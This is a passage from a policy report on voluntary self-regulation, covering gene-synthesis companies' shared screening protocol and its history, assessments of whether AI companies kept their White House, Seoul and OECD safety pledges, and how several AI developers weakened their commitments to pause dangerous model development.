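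*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* instead proposes requiring AI developers to buy insurance, preferably from an insurer they own together, as the utilities own NEIL. The insurer could set safety conditions, and the government could protect it from antitrust claims. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurance companies, already covered the utilities' liability to the public before Three Mile Island and had not prevented the accident. The paper takes this as a sign that an insurer owned by the companies themselves may police them better, though it notes that nobody knows how many accidents the older insurer prevented.

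## Why did gene-synthesis companies settle on a shared screening protocol?

Gene-synthesis companies chemically build DNA from sequences that customers submit, then ship it to them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that most purchases come from drug companies, universities and contract research firms. But some sequences come from dangerous viruses or carry instructions for making toxins, so a supplier that filled every order without checking the sequence could help someone make a weapon.

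US law does not require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders, but in 2009 five of the largest agreed on a written procedure, the Harmonized Screening Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Seventeen years later, it is still the industry's main reference.

### Why suppliers began to check orders

In 2002 scientists in New York State reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's checks to about that time. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to screen, agreed to try software that compared orders with the genomes of restricted pathogens.

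Suppliers also had legal reasons to be careful. The US government restricts some genetic material in its own right, and a supplier can be liable for sending it to an unauthorised customer. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might implicate them in this crime.

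In June 2006, the Guardian revealed that one of its reporters had used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible. Epstein and colleagues think suppliers probably took the story as a warning that real misuse would damage the whole industry.

That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis to coordinate their security practices and lobby for sensible rules before anything went wrong. They agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

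### Two standards in one year

Five German suppliers formed a separate body, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007 and circulated a draft code of conduct in 2008. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer and public-policy expert at the University of California, Berkeley, helped write it. Under the code, software compared each order with GenBank, the US government's database of public DNA sequences, and a human expert decided which entry was the closest match. If that entry was worrying, the supplier investigated the customer. According to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*, the supplier had to refuse the order unless the customer was legitimate and could show that the research was benevolent.

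The experts' time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. If expert review adds an average of $20 to the cost of an order, that is 2 percent of the price of a $1,000 gene, but 20 percent once the same gene sells for $100.

In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a cheaper protocol in which software would compare orders with a list of worrying sequences and no human would analyse the results. The companies would keep the list up to date. Neither company belonged to the IASB, which had just announced that it would publish its final code in November. The journal Nature called the dispute a "standards war".

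The proposal was faster and cheaper, but it lasted only a few weeks. Critics said it was less comprehensive than the methods many companies already used, and its sponsors withdrew it by September. Maurer and M. Fischer wrote in 2010 that the IASB's procedure matched what many suppliers were already doing. Those suppliers could adopt the IASB's stricter standard without changing their practices, whereas adopting the cheaper one would have meant publicly weakening their screening. Maurer was not neutral, because he had helped write the code, but this explanation fits how quickly the proposal collapsed.

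The IASB completed its code on 3 November 2009, at a meeting that GeneArt also attended. The companies there could not agree whether a supplier should try to work out what an ordered gene does, and the code left that decision to each company. Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* quotes an FBI official, Edward You, who doubted that anyone could settle the matter in "a hotel conference room". Maurer said the association would invite everyone in the industry to adopt the code.

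Sixteen days later GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced their own consortium, the IGSC, with its own protocol.

| | IASB code | GeneArt and DNA2.0 proposal | IGSC protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software compares orders with | GenBank | A selected list of sequences | A database of regulated pathogens, plus a public one such as GenBank |
| Who judges a worrying match | A human expert | Nobody; the check is automatic | A human expert |
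| What happened in 2009 | Completed on 3 November | Withdrawn by September | Announced on 19 November |

GeneArt and DNA2.0 had therefore accepted the expert review they had tried to do without a few months earlier. The IASB had prevailed on method, but the industry adopted the larger companies' version of the protocol.

### What the protocol asks of its members

Members have to screen the complete sequence of every gene order. When the software finds a worrying match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it, or accept it subject to further checks on the customer. Customers have to give their institution, shipping address and contact details, and members check their names against government lists. If the order contains a restricted sequence, members also verify the customer independently and ask what the DNA is for. Members keep their screening records for eight years.

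The consortium has revised the protocol three times.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | November 2009 | Covered sequence screening, customer screening, records, refusing and reporting orders, and legal compliance |
| 2.0 | November 2017 | Required yearly updates of the shared pathogen database and set clearer limits on who could buy genes from regulated pathogens |
| 2.1 | May 2020 | Recommended screening for some mixtures of short DNA strands |
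| 3.0 | September 2024 | Followed new US guidance and gave more advice on verifying customers |

### Why this consortium lasted when the first one did not

Three of the IGSC's five founders had belonged to the consortium that faded after 2006. They feared a scandal both times, so that fear cannot explain why only the second attempt lasted.

One difference was that the second group began with a procedure. Like the Nano Risk Framework, the protocol set out what a company should do at each step. Members could change a step without reopening the whole agreement, but they took eight years to make the first revision.

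The group was also small and dominated its market. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reports the founders' estimate that they had about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Five companies can reach an agreement much more easily than fifty, and companies with most of the sales have the most to lose if the public turns against synthetic DNA.

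Government support probably mattered more than either. In 2006 an official advisory board recommended compulsory common standards for screening. The federal working group that followed up preferred voluntary guidance, which officials could update as the science changed and which needed no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol. The final version, published in October 2010, was the first national screening guidance anywhere, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

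HHS wrote the guidance with existing industry protocols in mind, and the IGSC could announce that the draft was largely consistent with its own protocol. Some people in the industry thought the government had set a lower standard than companies already met. With few changes, members could now present the protocol as a way to follow official advice. By 2019, *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* described the protocol as extra detail on how to carry out the guidance, although the protocol had come first.

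Other institutions began to rely on the protocol. A 2022 California law directs the state's public universities to consider the IGSC's criteria when writing rules for buying synthetic DNA. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese suppliers, take part in the consortium even though China has no national screening policy.

Pressure from large customers may also have helped. Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* looks for the market factors that make private standards stable, and such pressure is an obvious candidate. A drug company that depends on synthetic DNA has reason to avoid a supplier that might be caught up in a scandal, so membership of the IGSC would bring a club benefit. But it is hard to tell how much this mattered in 2009. Epstein and colleagues mention criticism of the cheaper standard without attributing it to customers. They also cite a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute,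 which found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily. The report still argued that requiring federally funded scientists to buy from compliant suppliers would create "a strong incentive". That requirement would have added little if most large customers had already insisted on screening.

### How much of the market does it cover?

The founders' figure of 80 percent is the best available estimate of the protocol's coverage, but it dates from 2009 and comes from the companies themselves. More recent accounts are vaguer. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

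The figure also measures capacity, so it can be high even if most companies do not take part, as with the EPA's 33/50 programme. Reaching the largest producers might be enough for a routine pollutant, but it is less reassuring here because someone with bad intentions needs only one supplier that does not check.

Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder of biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Benchtop synthesizers are machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The target suggests that Sentinel Bio thinks the share is lower now.

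It also aims to keep bad actors from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. Most voluntary schemes would benefit from publishing members' results in full, but a public ranking of gene-synthesis suppliers could show criminals which ones have the weakest screening.

### What the consortium cannot enforce

A supplier can free ride by staying out of the IGSC, saving the cost of screening and charging less. The saving has grown as DNA has become cheaper. Respondents to a 2020 HHS request for comments said that screening had risen markedly as a share of the cost of making short DNA strands, because suppliers still needed skilled staff to follow up on matches. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) had already reported doubts about whether voluntary screening would remain feasible.

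Joining also does not guarantee good screening. Epstein and colleagues describe interviews with 18 companies in 2024. The interviewers found that the sensitivity of screening varied and that companies evaluated their own systems differently. They blamed a lack of standardised oversight. The government also had not published a definitive list of sequences to look for, so two conscientious suppliers could reach different decisions about the same order.

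Outside tests have found gaps at members as well as non-members. The IGSC called one such study, in 2024, misleading. It said that the suppliers had known the orders came from prominent university laboratories and that its members had screened them correctly. The dispute is hard to settle without an agreed test. In 2024, an industry working group recommended creating one. The group became a permanent body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, but by June 2026 it had not issued any test sets or standards.

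### From federal funding rules to proposed laws

With his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden tried to use the government's buying power, much as the Venter Institute had suggested. Under the resulting framework, which the White House first released in April 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers, but suppliers could vouch for themselves. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is one short paragraph in which the company declares that it complies and promises to update the statement if anything changes.

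The order also required two federal agencies to develop standards and tests, which would have given these declarations more substance. Neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The purchasing rule was due to take effect on 26 April. On 5 May, Trump signed another order directing agencies to revise or replace the framework by August and to plan for screening beyond federally funded research.

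The August deadline passed without a new policy, and some scientists no longer knew which guidelines applied. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had called on Congress to write the research funding requirements into law. Without such a law, a supplier may spend money to comply with one president's rule, only for the next president to withdraw the rule.

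The White House finally issued a much stricter replacement on 5 November 2026. Suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to send orders through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, as the IGSC's members already do. NIST will set the standards and test screening services and suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Researchers can lose their funding over violations and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

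These rules will not apply in full until October 2027, and they leave out privately funded buyers. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation that has helped to develop screening tools, also points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a later administration can revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on available funding.

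A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would also cover private buyers. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want dangerous sequences. The House has its own bipartisan bill. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, and NTI was urging it to combine and pass them early in its next session. Legislators in California and New York have introduced state bills.

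Many suppliers support compulsory screening. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for it, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers may well be worried about misuse, but they also have a commercial reason, since they already pay for screening and a law would make competitors that don't screen pay for it too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly written law could protect large companies from new rivals, because large companies can comply more easily than small ones.

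Britain still relies on voluntary guidance, which it published in October 2024 for suppliers and users. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

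## Have AI companies done what they pledged?

A tester can check a gene-synthesis company by ordering a dangerous sequence and seeing whether the company ships it. Most AI companies' pledges are harder to check because they are broader and the evidence comes mainly from what the companies choose to publish. That evidence suggests they have done part of what they promised. By the end of 2024, the companies that had made commitments to the White House had public proof of keeping about half of them. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies known to have signed similar commitments launched in Seoul had published the safety framework those commitments called for.

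### Turning eight promises into thirty questions

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments filled three pages and did not define what would count as keeping them.

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote their own test. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

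In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance research on AI safety, advance privacy, protect children and manage the risks of AI proactively. The researchers turned each of the first four promises into a question and left out the fifth. For a yes on the first question, they required a company to name its trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this requirement.

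The researchers scored the question about protecting children more leniently, giving credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76 percent. This is only moderate agreement, because two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The team settled the other 117 by discussion and blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

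### How the companies scored

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple came last at 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
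| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help to solve society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The study gives two averages for the commitment to protect weights because its results for Palantir are inconsistent. The summary lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which makes the average 17 percent, while the detailed results give Palantir full marks, which makes it 23 percent. Protecting weights was the companies' weakest area by either average.

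The companies' score for marking AI-generated content, their highest, is misleading because eight of the 16 made no models that produce sound or images and still received full marks. Without those eight scores, the overall average would fall from 53 to 50 percent.

Other points were also easy to earn. Every company reported what its models could do, which is good practice but also advertises the models. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

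### What the scores can't show

Companies scored zero for conduct they did not disclose. This standard is demanding because only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights very well and say nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise. But for each indicator on protecting weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the need for secrecy does not fully excuse the others.

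The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues took the companies' own documents at face value and did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

It is unclear which models the promises covered. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Read literally, most of the commitments placed no obligations on an early signatory whose models never surpassed the best of mid-2023. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring each company on its main model at the end of 2024.

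The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Measuring the pledge's effect would have required a score for each company just before it signed, and scores for similar companies that never signed.

Comparisons between signatories don't solve this. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed in September 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for everyone else. Membership may not explain that gap, because the Forum includes the largest developers, which have more staff to write safety documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' businesses already fitted the commitments better, which would be another case of self-selection.

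### Who published a framework after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and at least four more joined later. Their main promise was that each would publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was easier to check than most of the promises made to the White House.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with AI safety frameworks in September 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, counted 12 by December 2025.

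| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Had not published one | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Not mentioned in the assessment | IBM, Samsung | – |

Some of the 12 were late. xAI, for instance, released its final version in August 2025, six months after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026.

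A missing framework matters less at a company that has stopped competing to build the most advanced models than at Mistral or Z.ai, which are still competing.

### What the frameworks say

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them, and who makes the decisions. Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion.

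Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent.

One criterion is whether a company says how much risk it will accept. It could state the number of deaths or the amount of economic damage it considers intolerable, or describe an intolerable scenario. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on this topic. Most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. None had a proper process for discovering kinds of risk that it had not already listed, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

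Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of practice. Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risks. But inexperience can't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent, three times the median. On risk governance, which depends less on new science, it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent.

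The scores involve judgement, and SaferAI was not fully independent, because it had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework. G42's framework came third, with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 received favourable treatment.

The ranking also depends on what is measured. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, 21 percent to 20 percent, because Meta made more explicit commitments to study how a model might cause harm. AI Lab Watch, which considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

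### Following a framework is a separate question

A framework is a promise, and a good score for it doesn't show whether the company keeps it. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. A company with a thin framework may also do careful work that it doesn't describe.

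Suppose one company promises to delay any model that helps untrained volunteers plan a biological attack in a controlled trial. Another says that it "may consider further safeguards as appropriate". If both release a model that gave such help in the trial, only the first has broken its promise. A study that measured only adherence would therefore favour the second company, because its promise is nearly impossible to break. Comparing only the companies' written frameworks would favour the first, even if it ignored the results of its own trial.

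Phrases like "may consider" are common in AI companies' frameworks, including in passages about pausing development. Stelling and colleagues scored such wording lower than firm commitments because outsiders can't use it to predict or check a company's decisions.

A company can also remove a promise before it becomes inconvenient. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability limits above which stronger measures would apply. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded its limits on cyberattack abilities. The final framework, published the next month, omitted the draft's limits, so Grok 4 could not breach them. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, and the draft was not binding.

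Even a specific framework that a company follows exactly may not ensure safety. The 65 criteria test whether a framework includes elements such as a danger threshold, but not whether the company has set them at a sensible level. An outside auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company follows its framework, but would also need evidence on how well the safeguards work to judge whether the framework is adequate. The chemical industry's audits had a similar gap, since they set no limit on emissions.

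### Reporting to the OECD

In the OECD's reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code of conduct, organisations answer 39 open-ended questions, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The answers appear online under each organisation's name, so a company can get public credit for them, whereas the submissions Britain requested on nanomaterials were confidential.

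The first round eventually brought in 25 reports. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 more for 2026, and at least 15 of the original 25 organisations had filed again, a respectable share for a voluntary scheme. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft filed in both years, while Meta and xAI filed in neither.

Pledges to report did not reliably predict which organisations would do so. Of the roughly 55 organisations on the OECD's May 2026 list of pledges, only about 20 had a report online six months later. Amazon and Mistral were among those without one, although Amazon had filed in 2025. Anthropic filed a report without having pledged to. The OECD accepts reports all year, so some of the missing ones may still arrive, but its next review will not include any filed after 1 September.

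The reports are also hard to compare. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found that 13 of the first 24 organisations described practices across the whole company, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Several marked multiple questions "not applicable". Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages, Anthropic's at 10, and that of MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, at 22. Length is a poor measure of quality, especially as about a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, but a customer comparing two developers would have to do much of the work of matching up their reports.

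The OECD publishes the reports without checking them. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* says participants strongly opposed any ranking because it might penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. The objection is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But without checks or rankings, a company gets the same recognition for a vague report as for a candid one.

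The main benefit of reporting so far may be better coordination inside the companies. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. According to one theory, the chemical industry's code worked in a similar way, by reminding managers of things they already had reason to do. In both cases, the evidence comes from the participants.

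### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for restrictions on AI. Its website promotes a campaign called Protect What's Human.

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used public documents, press reports, test results and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from A+ to F, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

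| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Framework score, December 2025 | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | – | No framework | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | No framework | D− | D− |
| xAI | – | 16% | D | F |
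| DeepSeek | – | No framework | D | F |
| Mistral | – | No framework | – | F |

The index lists OpenAI's summer grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C seems correct, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three assessments, but the assessments aren't independent of one another. All three depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that documents its work well will tend to do well in each. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess the frameworks.

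The institute's campaigning also influenced what it measured. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could keep every promise and still do badly on both. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and outside experts gave the grades, so the institute's views probably explain little of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. Those views may have had more influence on the decision to grade companies against an absolute standard that none comes close to meeting.

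A company can also get a low grade without having broken a pledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no pledge by not publishing a framework. The index gives better evidence of broken pledges where it tracks specific commitments over time.

### The pledges against the five tests

On *participation* and *coverage*, AI companies have done better than the nanomaterial makers. Few organisations signed, but they included most of the leading American developers. The White House commitments did not include xAI, but it later signed the Seoul commitments. The largest gap is in China, where Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments but had not published frameworks by December 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. As with gene synthesis, high coverage is less reassuring when one careless developer could do great harm.

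The main weakness is the quality of what AI companies disclose. Most of the large developers publish a great deal, whereas the nanomaterial schemes struggled to get companies to report anything. But the developers rarely publish the information an outsider would need to tell whether they have kept a promise, and the promises are often too vague to judge.

It is too early to say much about whether these schemes will last. The White House commitments survive almost in name only. Nobody withdrew them when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the White House had never created a way to monitor them. The Hiroshima scheme has completed one reporting round and received more reports in the next. The leading developers are still updating their frameworks, though laws in Europe and the United States now give them reasons to do so besides the Seoul pledge.

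The best evidence that companies changed their conduct is that the number of published frameworks rose from four to 12 after Seoul. The pledge gave companies a specific task and a deadline, and at most eight of them can have published because of it. Some of those eight might have published anyway, to prepare for European law or to keep up with competitors. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published. This would be expected if the pledge worked, but also if only companies already willing to publish had signed.

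A promise to publish a document is also much easier to keep than a promise to stop work on a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own.

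## Why did AI companies weaken their promises to pause?

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated level of danger before adequate safeguards are ready. Anthropic made one in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. The company says it did so mainly because a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Critics reply that a promise never constrained anyone if companies drop it when they face competition.

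### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and run without human help.

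Each level had its own safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place, it would pause training, delay release, or both.

The company also described how a pause would begin. It would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the danger point were 600 units, for example, the alarm should sound from 100, and a model that raised no alarm at 99 would be tested again at 396, still short of 600. After an alarm, Anthropic would stop training until it had either shown that the test was too cautious or put the next level's safeguards in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would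 lock down access and consider deleting it.

Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify catastrophic risk from its own. It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

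In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

### How the promises came to depend on competitors

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. The main text of the policy's May 2025 version still promised to pause training if the required security was not ready. But a footnote to a paragraph about changing the policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the world's total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government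 to act.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. They include strong protection against governments trying to steal model weights, which Williams and Freund say Anthropic had previously committed to providing itself.

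An appendix still contains a promise to delay. It applies in two situations, and only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
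- *Competitors are careful.* If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is not clearly ahead and even one close rival has poor safeguards, even if the others have excellent ones. Even when Anthropic is ahead, a long delay could use up its lead and so end the duty before its own safeguards are ready.

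According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could lower if competitors were lax, but now starts with a lower one that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has not removed any safeguards already in use. In July, after four more revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had the appendix on competitors.

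OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added their own competitor clauses. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The conditions for doing so included acknowledging the change publicly and checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

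Google DeepMind was less strict from the start. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) let the company either pause a model or add other safeguards. Under the next version, the company's adoption of the framework's measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. This wording already allowed for competition, because the promise might not cover a model that gave no more help in causing a catastrophe than rival models did.

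| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards are not ready (2023) | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | October 2024 |
| Anthropic | As above, with the 2024 exception | Will delay highly capable models only if clearly ahead or if all close rivals are careful | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | No further development of models at "critical" risk after safeguards (2023) | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | April 2025 |
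| Google DeepMind | Put a model on hold or add other protections if safeguards are not ready (2024) | Adoption of safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them | February 2025 |
| Meta | Stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe (2025) | Weakened or dropped, according to the Future of Life Institute | By June 2026 |

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index thought that such retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

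Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses within six months of Anthropic's 2024 footnote. They may have followed Anthropic's example, but all three companies also faced the same competition.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that stopped also loses influence and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

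This resembles the free riding in the ten-firm example, but Anthropic argues that stopping alone could harm the public as well as the company. That may be true if the company that stops is more careful than its rivals and its pause does not persuade any of them to slow down. But every leading developer can make the same argument about itself, and if they all believe it, none of them will stop.

Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. The thresholds were hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish.

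Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. But it could not make a strong public case from uncertain results, and political priorities had shifted towards growth and competitiveness.

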